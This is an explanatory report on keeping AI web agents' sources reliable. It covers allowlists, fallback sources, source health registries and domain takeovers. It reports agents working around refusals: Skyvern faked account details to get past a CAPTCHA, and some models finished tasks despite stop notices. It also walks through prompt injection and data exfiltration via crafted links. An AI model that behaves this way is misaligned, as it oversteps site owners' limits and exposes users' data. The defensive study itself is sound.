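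Two sources can also share a mistake, for example if both repeat the same press release or belong to the same propaganda network. An agent with time for only one fallback should prefer a source that has a different owner and host from the unavailable one and got the fact independently. The agent can't easily check all this while a user waits, which is a reason to choose fallbacks in advance and keep them in a registry.

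### Do agents stop when a site refuses them?

Agents behave very differently when they cannot reach a source. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes agents that met a CAPTCHA on test websites the researchers had built. Claude's Chrome extension refused to solve one kind of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts. Skyvern, another web agent, sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly or tried to get in by creating an account with made-up details.

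A single product can also have a mixed record. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Agents sometimes obey a plain written request to keep out. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server whose login notice prohibited automated access and told AI agents to disconnect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini each withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, rarely registered the notice. Without the notice, agents completed the task in 98 of 100 trials. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials when its instructions said that the owner had authorised the check, which may well be the right decision.

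Agents responded less reliably to requests to stop that arrived halfway through a task. When a stop notice appeared at the end of a command's output, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini mentioned it in any of 20 trials. When the same notice appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested only with the notice in the command output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials. These are older models working on a server, and web pages may be different. But a fetched page also reaches the model as a tool's output, so an agent could overlook a request for automated visitors to leave if it appeared in the middle of an article.

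Munirathinam also tested a method that doesn't depend on the model, in which a program inspected each tool result and ended the task as soon as it found the stop notice. It worked in all 120 trials with six models, whereas the same models stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120. The program is bound to work whenever it recognises the notice, and Munirathinam's notice had a fixed format that software could match exactly. Most websites' refusals have no standard wording, or come as a challenge page with a 200 status, so a fetch tool would first have to recognise them. A 401, 403 or 429 response is easy to recognise, and the tool could then block the agent from trying to reach the same page by another route unless the user stepped in.

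## What does a list of permitted domains protect against?

An *allowlist* is a list of the only domains an agent may fetch. As with Munirathinam's stop program, software makes the decision and the model can't override it. The list works best against imitations. If a developer lists a shop's real domain, the agent can't fetch a clone at an unlisted address, even if nobody has recognised it as a clone. A list can also limit where an agent sends private data. It gives less protection against false information, because genuine sites publish that too, and none against dead links or empty pages.

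### How the check works

The part of a web address that matters here is the *host*, the name of the machine the fetcher will connect to. In https://data.example.gov/reports, the host is data.example.gov. Suppose a developer lists example.gov, the domain of an imaginary government department. For each address the agent wants to open, the software should:

1. Parse the address and take out the host.
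2. Convert the host to lower case and remove any dot at the end.
3. Accept the host if it is exactly example.gov, or if it ends with ".example.gov", including the first dot.
4. Refuse any other host before sending a request.
5. If the server replies with a redirect, repeat the check on the new address before following it.

The end of the name matters because whoever registers a domain controls every name to the left of it. The department therefore controls data.example.gov. But example.gov.other.com is a subdomain of other.com, whose owner can put any words in front of that domain. The table shows how two shortcuts fail.

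| Host | Starts with "example.gov" | Ends with "example.gov" | Correct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| example.gov | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| data.example.gov | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| example.gov.other.com | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| notexample.gov | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

Parsing has to come before the check against the list because an address can contain a trusted name outside the host. In https://example.gov@other.com, example.gov is a username because it comes before the @ sign, and the fetcher connects to other.com.

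Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to make the first of these mistakes. It checked only whether a domain started with a trusted name, such as modelcontextprotocol.io, according to *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. An attacker could have set up modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com and received requests that the user had never approved, possibly with private data in them. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-24052*. Neither entry reports an actual attack.

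The documentation for Docker's *Fetch Tool*, which lets agents read web pages, describes a check that follows all five steps. If a listed site redirects to an unlisted one, the tool stops before reading anything from the second site. Because the check compares only text, a listed name could still lead to a machine inside the developer's own network. The tool therefore checks again after the DNS lookup and by default refuses private network addresses.

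Some lists don't cover subdomains. Anthropic documents a separate list of links that open without a confirmation prompt, and an entry there for https://example.com doesn't cover https://blog.example.com. This is safer if different people run the subdomains, but somebody has to add each subdomain.

### Why the check belongs in code

A developer could instead put the list in the model's instructions and tell it to open nothing else. This would often work, but a malicious page can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction (*prompt injection*). For example, a product review might include a sentence telling AI assistants to confirm the price at another address. Training and instructions make a model less likely to obey, but *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) points out that these defences work only probabilistically, so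 attackers can get around them. Code that compares the requested domain with the list gives the same result whatever the page contains.

Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, argues that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank account and email. If an agent visited 100 malicious pages, and each independently had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Vardanyan founded a company that makes browser agents, and the argument draws on experience with its product rather than a controlled test. However, the argument fits the ScamWorld results, in which agents rarely judged a site by its URL.

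### Domain filters in current products

OpenAI and Anthropic let developers restrict their web tools to listed domains. Docker's tool has a similar filter, and GitHub has network rules for coding agents. In all four, listing a domain also covers its subdomains.

| Tool | Allowed and blocked lists together | Effect of `*.example.gov` | Rules for parts of a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | Unclear | Not documented | Not documented |
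| Anthropic web search | No | Rejected as invalid | Yes |
| Anthropic web fetch | No | Rejected as invalid | No |
| Docker fetch tool | No | Allows subdomains only | No |
| GitHub agent firewall | Yes, and blocked entries win | Allows subdomains and example.gov itself | Optional |

A developer who copies a list from one product to another may therefore get a different result. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry such as example.com/blog works in Anthropic's web search tool but never matches a page in its web fetch tool. If both tools use the same list, Claude could find an article in a search and then be unable to open it.

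OpenAI lets developers list up to 100 allowed domains or 100 blocked ones. An example in its documentation, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows five health sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. The example also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, although the "or" in the stated limit suggests that a developer has to choose one kind of list. Blocking them should make no difference, because none is on the allowed list.

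Two developers have reported that OpenAI's filter didn't always work. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a forum post, reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, by rhyannonjoy, describes an informal test in which the allowlist worked once with an older version of the tool and failed in every later run with the newer one. These are small tests, and the cause may have been the developers' own software or a fault that OpenAI has since fixed. OpenAI's tool can return every address it consulted, so a developer can check them against the list and discard an answer that used an unlisted site. This doesn't help if the request has already sent private data to that site.

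A filter on a web tool also covers only that tool. If the agent can run code, that code may be able to download a page that the filter would have refused. The firewall in GitHub's *Network Permissions* covers the whole agent program, including commands that the agent runs. By default, it allows only basic infrastructure, such as security certificates and updates for the Ubuntu operating system. Developers can add groups of domains, such as the sites that supply Python software.

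GitHub also replaces links to unlisted domains in the agent's output with "(redacted)". Otherwise, a malicious page could get the agent to write a link containing private data, and a person who clicked on it would send the data out.

Anthropic similarly restricts code that Claude runs in Claude Science. According to *Network requirements*, the traffic goes through a filter on the user's own computer, which allows only listed domains. By default, users can add domains themselves, so the list may differ between colleagues, but an organisation can manage it centrally instead.

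### Protecting data and choosing sources

An allowlist can be used to prevent private data from leaking or to exclude unreliable sources. These purposes are easy to confuse, but a list that works well for one may not suit the other.

Suppose an agent that handles a shop's returns can see customers' names and addresses. A malicious page contains an instruction to open collector.example.net/log?name=, followed by a customer's details. If the agent complies, the request itself delivers the data to the attacker, whatever the server sends back. An allowlist that omits this domain blocks the request. Anthropic lets developers set an allowlist, and it also bars Claude from fetching addresses it has made up. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the allowlist "a much stronger mechanism" against such attacks, provided that developers are strict about which domains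 they list.

A developer needs to know who can read what an agent sends to each domain in order to protect data, but choosing sources depends on who writes the pages and how careful they are. A company's internal server may be safe for customer data but contain nothing worth citing. A public discussion site may have excellent answers about software, but anyone can open an account there and read what an agent posts.

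Lists that protect data usually have to be short. Vardanyan gives the example of an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales database. It should be able to reach only Salesforce and the system the records come from. A research agent needs to reach many more sites. OpenAI recommends that developers run public web searches and lookups of private records in separate requests. If the request that reads the web contains no private data, its list can be longer without much risk of a leak.

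A *blocklist*, which names forbidden domains and allows the rest, is weak for both purposes. An attacker can register a new domain in minutes, and blocking known propaganda sites hardly changed Claude's answers in GDI's small test. A blocklist also lets through a forbidden domain respelled with a look-alike letter, such as a Cyrillic "а", because the new spelling isn't on the list. An allowlist refuses the respelled domain for the same reason. Somebody could still paste the look-alike into the allowlist, so Anthropic has advised developers to prefer plain Latin characters and to check their lists for suspicious ones.

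### How to choose the entries

One way to build a list is to rely on institutions that have already checked the sites' owners. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, did this for a Japanese test of fact-checking. They took 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and had three professional annotators check each claim against web pages. The pages had to come from a list of 1,397 domains in four groups:

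| Group | Entries | Who vetted them |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Five domain endings for government, local government, universities, companies and other organisations | The Japanese domain registry, which issues these names only to verified organisations |
| Media | 73 newspapers, broadcasters and other media organisations | The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association |
| Companies | 1,029 listed companies | The Tokyo Stock Exchange |
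| Wikipedia references | 322 domains cited at least twice on Japanese Wikipedia pages about topics such as politics and disasters | Wikipedia's editors |

The counts add up to more than 1,397, presumably because some domains belong to more than one group. Niwa and colleagues left out blog hosts because readers often can't tell who wrote a page or who is responsible for it. They also left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might have given the annotators a ready-made verdict. Leaving out fact-checking sites makes sense for a test, but an assistant that answers real questions would have no reason to do the same.

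These institutions check different things. The registry confirms that an organisation exists, which is good evidence that a site is genuine but not that its contents are accurate. The list permits every domain with the ending for companies, so it admits any company that can register one, including a company that sells a useless cure. The newspaper association's editorial standards come closer to checking accuracy. The stock exchange's rules mostly help make a company's statements about its own business reliable.

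The annotators' choices suggest that the groups also differ in usefulness. Within the core group, government sites supplied 30.4% of the pages available to the annotators but 38.0% of those they used as evidence. Company sites supplied 34.8% of the available pages and 31.9% of those used.

Another approach is to list sites with a bad record. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two public lists into a dataset of 2,672 domains with known credibility problems. Each domain has a score between 0 and 1. At least half of it comes from the domain's category, such as "fake" (0.0), "unreliable" (0.2) or "mixed" (0.5). Smaller parts come from ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, the number of fact-checks, the site's popularity and its age. A fake news site gains at most 0.05 for being old, so it can't become credible just by staying online.

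A developer can't turn CRED-1 into an allowlist by permitting every domain that isn't in it. Loth and colleagues warn that the reliability of a missing domain is unknown. It could be a good local newspaper or a clone site created last week. Half of the domains in CRED-1 are in the "mixed" category, so blocking every domain in the dataset would also block some factual reporting.

CRED-1 also shows that checks for fraud are a poor way to judge accuracy. Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about malware and phishing, flagged only two of the 2,672 domains. The median domain was 14 years old, whereas phishing domains tend to be new. A rule against recently registered domains might therefore block a clone shop but would miss most of these sites. Popularity isn't a safe guide either, because 56 of the domains are among the 10,000 most popular on the web.

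Which domains belong on the list also depends on the subject. *Verified Misguidance* rates types of source separately for seven fields. For medical questions, government health agencies and peer-reviewed research get the top rating of 5, while wikis and forums get 1. But a programmer with an obscure error message might find the only answer on a forum, so a single list for every subject would either allow forums for medical questions or block them for programming questions.

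### Does restricting the sources improve the answers?

Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this in neurology. They put 130 questions to three of Perplexity's models, first with the whole web available and then with searches limited to aan.com and neurology.org, the domains of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN) and its journals. Half of the questions were factual, and half required the model to apply the guidelines to a patient's case. Each model answered every question four times in each condition. Two neurologists rated each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled their disagreements.

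| Perplexity model | Correct answers, open web | Correct answers, two domains only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

All three models improved, and the weakest improved most. The restriction cut the weakest model's share of wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7%. It barely changed that share for the two stronger models, so most of their gain came from inaccurate answers that became correct.

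The test favoured the restriction, however, because Masanneck and colleagues had written the questions from AAN guidelines, which are on the first of the two permitted domains and often on the second. The restriction therefore steered each model towards the source of the answers. A doctor who knows that the answer is in the AAN's guidelines could expect a similar benefit. The study doesn't show how a restricted agent would handle a question that the two sites don't cover. It might give a worse answer or none.

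The same problem affects a comparison with OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that uses only biomedical literature. OpenEvidence answered 82.5% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than the two stronger Perplexity models did with the restriction. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and OpenEvidence had to find the guidelines among a much larger collection.

Some of the benefit probably came from keeping poor sources out. When Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog or a general health site, the odds of a better rating were half as high. This is only a correlation, and it could arise if the model turns to blogs when a question is hard. For the strongest model, the type of source made no significant difference. The tests took place in March 2025, and current models may gain less from a list if they are better at ignoring poor sources.

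### What a list can't stop

A domain rule treats every page on a domain alike, but many domains host pages by thousands of unrelated people. If a developer permits a blog host or a code-sharing site, the agent can read anything that anyone publishes there. Some hosts give each customer a subdomain, and a filter that automatically includes subdomains will admit them all.

Website owners have had similar trouble with lists of the domains allowed to supply scripts for a page. Security researchers found that many of these lists gave little protection because they included large shared domains from which an attacker could load a usable script.

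Developers can reduce this problem by listing a single subdomain or, where the tool allows it, one part of a site. Limiting access to part of a site is harder for a firewall, because encryption normally hides everything in the address after the host. GitHub's firewall has an optional setting that decrypts the traffic to apply rules to the full address. The firewall can then read everything the agent sends and receives, so the developer has to protect it carefully.

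A web archive is an extreme case of a shared host. If a developer adds the Wayback Machine to the list so that an agent can recover dead pages, the agent can also read archived copies of clone sites and propaganda. The address of each archived copy contains the original address, so the software could extract the original and check it against the list too.

The list will admit a page from a genuine, careful publisher even if the publisher is wrong, or if an attacker has broken into the site or left a malicious comment under an article. For important facts, an agent can look for a second listed source that has independent information. If the model follows a malicious instruction on a trusted page, a short list still limits the damage, because the agent can't send data to a domain that isn't listed.

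A lapsed domain that a fraudster has bought also passes the check, because its name still matches the list. Subdomains have a similar weakness. Suppose the department once pointed data.example.gov at a rented cloud service and later cancelled the service without removing the DNS entry. In some cases, another customer of the cloud company can claim the abandoned space and publish pages at data.example.gov. Listing only the exact hosts an agent needs reduces this risk, but somebody still has to keep checking who controls them.

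Narrow lists lose coverage too. Niwa and colleagues began with something like their core and media groups, then added the other two groups because annotators in a pilot study needed sources from outside the first two. Even with all 1,397 domains, the annotators couldn't settle 29% of the claims. Only two claims had no page from a listed domain, so the usual problem was that the available pages didn't contain the answer.

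Niwa and colleagues didn't repeat the exercise on the open web, so it isn't clear how much of the 29% was due to the list. Some of the claims may have been impossible to settle from any source. The annotators also saw at most ten pages per claim and no PDF files, a format that governments often use for reports and statistics.

A list as long as this one wouldn't fit into OpenAI's filter, which is limited to 100 domains. A developer could keep a separate list for each subject and choose one to suit the question, but the wrong choice might exclude the best source. Reputable sites are also more likely to bar AI agents, so a carefully chosen list may contain many sources that the agent can't read.

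If the agent finds nothing on the permitted sites, the tool could let it search more widely and label the result as coming from an unapproved source. That may be reasonable for a question about a film but not for one about a drug dose, and a wider search would defeat the purpose of a list that protects private data. If the agent has to stay within the list, it should tell the user that the permitted sources didn't contain an answer, because the answer may well exist elsewhere.

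## Can a health registry keep a list of sources current?

An allowlist starts to go out of date as soon as somebody finishes checking it. Publishers delete pages, move to new domains, start blocking crawlers and let domain registrations lapse. The Internet Archive cites a 2021 analysis of about two million links in New York Times articles, in which a quarter of the links to specific pages no longer worked, along with 72% of the links from 1998. If nobody revisits the list, the agent will keep trying dead addresses and may trust content from a stranger who has bought a lapsed domain.

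A *health registry* is a maintained record of whether each listed source works and is still what it was when somebody approved it. It needs *domain governance*, the rules for adding, suspending, replacing and removing domains.

### What an entry records

Suppose a consumer-advice service runs an agent that answers questions about shops, and the shop's help site is one of its 500 sources. The entry might look like this:

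| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | help.example.com | The exact host that the agent may fetch |
| Owner | Example Ltd | Who should control the domain |
| Purpose | Current returns and delivery policies | What the agent may cite it for |
| Last good fetch | 3 December 2026 | When a check last found the page's main content |
| Kind of failure | None | Dead, blocked, empty or changed |
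| Fallback | Wayback Machine, for past policies only | What the agent may use instead |
| Reviewer | A named member of staff | Who answers for the entry |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027 | When the approval ends unless somebody renews it |

The registry should count a fetch as successful only if it returns the page's main content, so a 200 status isn't enough. Its check should use the agent's own fetcher, because a site may serve an ordinary browser and refuse ChatGPT-User. The check also has to bypass the AI company's cache, which can return old pages and errors.

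The expiry date makes a person review the source again even if no check has failed. If approvals last six months, 500 sources need 1,000 reviews a year, or about four every working day.

### One source from approval to removal

| State | What the agent does | Who may put a source in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Fetches the source | A reviewer, or software if the source was only suspect |
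| Suspect | Fetches it, with the fallback ready | Software, after one failed check |
| Suspended | Uses the fallback or gives no answer | Software, after repeated failures or a sign of a takeover; any reviewer |
| Replaced | Fetches the new domain and refuses the old one | A reviewer, with a second person's approval |
| Removed | Refuses the source | The person responsible for the whole list |

Suppose a reviewer approves the shop's help site in June, and a check on 1 September returns a 404 error. Software marks the source as suspect, but the agent keeps trying it because the fault may be brief. Checks on 4 and 7 September also fail, so the software suspends the source. The agent now tells users that it can't confirm the current returns policy.

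The reviewer finds that the shop has moved its help pages to a new domain. A search result isn't enough to confirm this, because a clone site could produce the same result. The reviewer looks for a link from the shop's main site or phones the company, and a colleague checks the evidence before the new domain goes live on the list. If the shop later closes, the person responsible for the list removes the entry but keeps its history, because without it someone might add the old domain again after a fraudster has bought it.

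Software can suspend a source without human approval because a mistaken suspension usually results only in a missing answer. A mistaken replacement could send users to a fraudster, so people should decide on replacements.

Wikipedia's trouble with archive.today shows why a temporary suspension is useful. According to Mitchsavl, an editor reported on 5 February 2026 that the archive's CAPTCHA page contained a suspicious script, which turned out to be using visitors' browsers to attack a blog. A formal discussion began two days later, and evidence of altered pages emerged on 18 February. More than 200 editors took part, and the main objection to removing the links was that many sources had no other archived copy. The discussion closed on 20 February with a decision to remove them. Fifteen days is quick for such a large discussion, but an agent could have cited many altered pages in that time.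 A registry could suspend such a source on the first day and leave the permanent decision to the discussion.

The decision also covered only English Wikipedia. French Wikipedia followed, but an administrator declined to block the archive across all Wikimedia projects because English Wikipedia's consensus wasn't enough to justify it. Organisations that share a registry would need to agree in advance whose decisions apply to everyone.

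### Checking links one at a time

Rao and colleagues tested a simpler tool, their link checker urlhealth, which gives each address one of four labels.

| Label | Response from the server | Copy in the Wayback Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 200 | Not checked |
| Dead | 404 | Yes |
| Likely hallucinated | 404 | No |
| Unknown | Any other code, or no connection | Not checked |

Three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions with urlhealth available, so they could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. Claude typically took four rounds and the other two models took two.

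| Model | Non-resolving links without the tool | With the tool, main result | With the tool, dead plus likely hallucinated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The third and fourth columns don't match, though they should. GPT-5.1's detailed results show 0.6% dead links and 1.8% likely hallucinated ones, so its main result of 0.6% seems to count only the dead links. That doesn't explain the other two models, whose main results match neither rate nor the sum of both. The detailed results cover every link a model proposed, perhaps including some it later dropped, which might explain part of the difference. If the combined 2.4% is right, GPT-5.1's rate of bad links fell about sevenfold instead of the reported 26-fold, which is still a large improvement.

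The starting figures are uncertain too. GPT-5.1's starting figure of 16.0% is almost twice its rate in Rao and colleagues' main study, even though urlhealth counts fewer kinds of error as failures. The model also gave about 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main study, which took links from the search records. If the starting figures also come from those records, some of the fall reflects a different set of links rather than better checking.

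The status of between 10% and 20% of the links remained unknown, mostly because sites refused or limited automated requests. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from their main study in a real browser. About 32% loaded normally, 57% led to working sites that blocked the browser, and 11% were dead. If the same share of GPT-5.1's unknown links were dead, its failure rate would rise by about two percentage points.

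The tool also did little for a model that ignored its results. In an early test, GPT-5-nano called urlhealth but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers weren't live. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary code delete the flagged links.

urlhealth isn't a registry, because it checks one link at one moment and keeps no history. It has no record of who should own a site or who approved it. It also counts silent fetch failures as live links.

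### Outages that last minutes

Checks every day or every few days are too slow for an outage that lasts ten minutes. Engineers handle these with a *circuit breaker*, software that stops calls to a failing service and tries again later. The names of its three states come from electrical circuits:

- **Closed:** requests go through as normal while the software counts errors.
- **Open:** after too many errors, the software blocks requests for a set time, and the agent uses a fallback.
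- **Half-open:** the software sends one test request. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

If the shop's server goes down, a breaker saves each user from waiting for a request that will probably fail. It also saves the server from a flood of retries as it recovers.

Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, tested a related method in 19 scenarios from customer support, travel booking and content moderation. The software treats an agent's tools as points on a map, gives each connection a weight, and finds the route to the goal with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, the software sets the weight of that tool's connections to infinity and calculates a new route. It consults the language model only if no route is left.

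| Method | Correct outcomes | Calls to the language model | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing routing | 19 of 19 | 9 | 0 |
| Model decides every step | 19 of 19 | 123 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow with backups | 16 of 19 | 0 | 3 |

In one of the silent failures, the fixed workflow paid a refund but couldn't notify the customer because email and text messaging were both down. It then finished without reporting an error.

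The result only weakly supports choosing fallbacks in advance, because Bholani used simulated tools and a simulated model, and did not test the proposed circuit breaker. Web sources are also harder to swap than payment services, because a preprint may give a different number from the published article, while a refund is the same whichever company processes it.

A breaker that counts errors will also stay closed when a source fails silently. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on data services that can return an empty result without an error, and 94 of 192 runs ended with an empty result. In some runs, models searched for "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service's term for the category was "it". Agents tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those 11 runs recovered any data. A registry could catch some of these faults by regularly querying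 each source for a fact that the reviewer has already recorded, such as the population in a past census.

### How many failures should raise an alarm?

Suppose the registry checks its 500 sources once a day, and each check of a working source has a 5% chance of failing because of a timeout or another temporary fault. That gives 500 × 0.05 = 25 false alarms a day, and a reviewer would probably soon stop reading them.

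If the registry raises an alarm only after three failures in a row, and the failures are independent, the chance of a false alarm for each working source is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. Across 500 sources, that is about 0.06 false alarms a day, or one every 16 days.

Waiting for three failed checks in a row slows detection. The registry suspends a dead source two days after the first failed check if it checks daily, and six days after if it checks every three days. Sources that fail intermittently are also harder to catch. A source that fails half of its checks has a one-in-eight chance of failing any given three consecutive checks.

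The calculation also depends heavily on the failures being independent, and often they aren't. In late January 2024, the Finnish legal site finlex.fi added a test for human visitors, according to URL change requests, a Wikipedia page where editors report broken or moved sites. Wikipedia's dead-link bot couldn't pass the test and treated working pages as dead. The test was still there in December, and an editor noticed only in April 2025 that it had gone. While the test was in place, three failures in a row were no better evidence of a dead site than one.

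If half of the 5% comes from sites that always block the checker, 12 or 13 of the 500 sources will fail every check, however many checks the registry requires. A second check from another network, with a different browser, would identify some of them. The registry should also record a refusal as a block, not a closure. The agent still needs a fallback for a site that blocks automated visitors, but the reviewer shouldn't replace or remove the site as if it had closed.

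### Wikipedia's dead-link bot

Wikipedia has run something like a registry for years. InternetArchiveBot looks for dead links in articles and adds links to archived copies. According to a talk at Wikimania, the conference of Wikipedia's contributors, the bot repaired 20 million links in a decade.

*InternetArchiveBot 2* (2016), a request for approval on Wikipedia, describes the bot's method. Each working link has a score of 3. A failed check subtracts one point, and a successful check restores the score to 3. Checks are at least three days apart, and the bot treats a link as dead when its score reaches 0. Another link checker, documented by Wikimedia, reports a link only if it has failed at least twice over at least a week.

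Before approving the bot, volunteers made its operators test it. In the first two trials it changed no articles, so people could inspect its decisions without harm to readers. One reviewer tried some of the links it had flagged and found that about two in five worked. Causes of such errors included a bug in how the software handled redirects that added or removed "www", and sites that rejected its user-agent header. After repairs, the operator estimated the false-positive rate at 0.1%, and a trial of 1,000 edits followed. A new registry could start the same way, by recording which sources it would suspend without suspending them.

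The bot stopped checking a link once it reached 0, which saved effort but left some errors in place. *Characterizing "Permanently Dead" Links on Wikipedia* (Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha, 2022) examined 10,000 links that the bot had marked as permanently dead. About 3% worked again, usually because the site had added a redirect to the page's new address. The paper recommends checking dead links occasionally, and a registry should do the same for its suspended sources.

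They also report that the bot fetches a link only once before declaring it dead, which conflicts with the three checks described in the approval discussion. The bot may have changed since 2016, or they may mean one request per check. The bot was usually right that a link was dead. When the Wayback Machine had saved a page after the bot marked it dead, the first such copy was an error 95% of the time.

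The bot was worse at finding archived copies. It missed a usable copy for more than 15% of the links, mostly because it treated a link as having no copy if the archive took too long to respond. After the researchers reported this, the Internet Archive ran a slower program that repaired 20,080 links. For almost half of the links, the archive had first tried to save the page only after the page stopped working. A registry can avoid that by saving a copy of each source on the day a reviewer approves it.

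People deal with domains that have moved. When redimps.co.uk became weareimps.com, an editor noticed that some old addresses worked under the new name and others didn't. A bot moved 105 links, but its operator then realised that the site returned a 200 (success) status for missing pages and had to run the bot again to add more archived copies. Replacing a domain can therefore require checking each page, even if the new domain is genuine.

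### When a stranger takes over a domain

Suppose the shop closes, its domain registration lapses and a gambling company buys example.com. The new site passes the allowlist and the certificate check. It also passes a liveness check, which tests only whether a server responds at the address, not who owns it.

The takeover can look like a recovery. While the domain is unregistered, the checks fail and the registry suspends the source. Then the new owner's site appears and the next check succeeds. A counter like the Wikipedia bot's would go back to 3. A registry should therefore allow only a person to restore a source whose DNS entry disappeared.

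Status codes can be misleading. Of the 10,000 links in Nyayachavadi and colleagues' sample, 1,650 returned a 200 status code, but only 305 led to working pages. One link to basketball results from a 2017 event in Baku redirected to an unrelated football site.

Registration records give better evidence because they include the date the domain was registered. If that date is later than the one the reviewer recorded, the domain has lapsed and been registered again. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of the Past*, used this test for 32 days in 2025. They found 1.5 million re-registered domains, of which customers of the security company Infoblox had looked up about 66,000. The researchers classified more than 9,000 of those as malicious, most often because they hosted gambling sites. Their classifier, which used each site's code, a screenshot and a language model's assessment,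 was right 98.1% of the time.

The records usually hide the owner's name, so a new date doesn't identify the new owner, but it is still a good reason to suspend the source. After a .com address expires, its owner typically has 30 to 45 days to renew it and another 30 to recover it, and the name goes back on sale about five days later. A registry that tracks expiry dates could therefore alert the reviewer about two months before a stranger can register the domain.

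If the shop's owner sells the domain directly, the registration date stays the same. Comparing the site with its saved copy can reveal the sale if the subject, language or company name has changed. This works best on pages that rarely change, such as the contact page, since a news homepage changes every day.

| What happened | Status code | Registration date | Comparison with saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
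| Domain lapsed and now hosts a gambling site | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Domain lapsed and the buyer restored the old pages | Misses it | Catches it | Probably misses it |
| Owner sold the domain to a gambling site | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Stranger claimed an abandoned subdomain | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it unless the content is a copy |
| Genuine owner redesigned the site | No alarm | No alarm | Possible false alarm |

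None of these checks would reliably catch someone who bought the shop's domain, kept its pages and changed only the address for parcels, so the reviewer would have to learn of the sale some other way.

Wikipedia's editors call a domain taken over by a stranger "usurped". They stop linking to the live site and keep the archived copy of the original page, or remove the link if no archived copy exists. According to an archived request on Wikipedia, empoweringindia.org appeared on 655 pages when its owner sold it to a gambling site. A bot had already changed the titles of some citations, apparently to match the new site. The "usurped" label prevents such mistakes by marking the link as one that other software should leave alone. An agent registry needs a similar label, because a program that looks for broken links may otherwise restore the usurped address.

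### Getting a change to every agent

A suspension protects users only after their agents receive it. Trusted Shops' *ADR-009* (2026) is a design document for a protocol that lets shopping agents check whether a recognised authority vouches for a shop. Each agent has a short list of authorities, and each entry must give the authority's domain and the exact address of its public keys. The agent uses these keys to check the authority's signatures on its statements about shops.

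Agents have to download the current keys at least once an hour. If someone steals a signing key, the authority deletes the matching public key from its page. Within an hour, every agent should reject statements signed with the stolen key, even those that haven't expired.

The fast route works only for keys. If the whole authority becomes untrustworthy, the agents' makers have to remove it through a software update, which Trusted Shops lists as a known limitation. The protocol also does not specify how agents receive the list of authorities, but one option is for them to download a signed list.

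A health registry could use that option for the whole list. The operator would sign each version so an attacker couldn't add a domain without the operator's key. Each version would also need a short expiry time, because an attacker could otherwise keep sending an agent last month's list, in which a hijacked domain is still listed as active.

Hourly updates make every agent depend on the registry. If the registry goes down for longer than the list is valid, an agent has to stop fetching or carry on with an expired list. Stopping is safer for an agent that makes payments, but one that looks up film times could reasonably carry on.

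### Has anyone tested a complete registry?

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of a full health registry of web sources for AI agents. Most research on registries concerns lists of agents and tools. *AgentHub* (2025) sets out a research agenda for a registry of agents, with signed descriptions and rules for publishing, deprecating and revoking entries. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five existing approaches, all of which help agents find other agents or tools. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes verified identities for agents, tools and services, with a process for updating and revoking them. These designs address some of the same identity and revocation problems, but they don't check whether a newspaper's page has disappeared or a shop's domain has a new owner.

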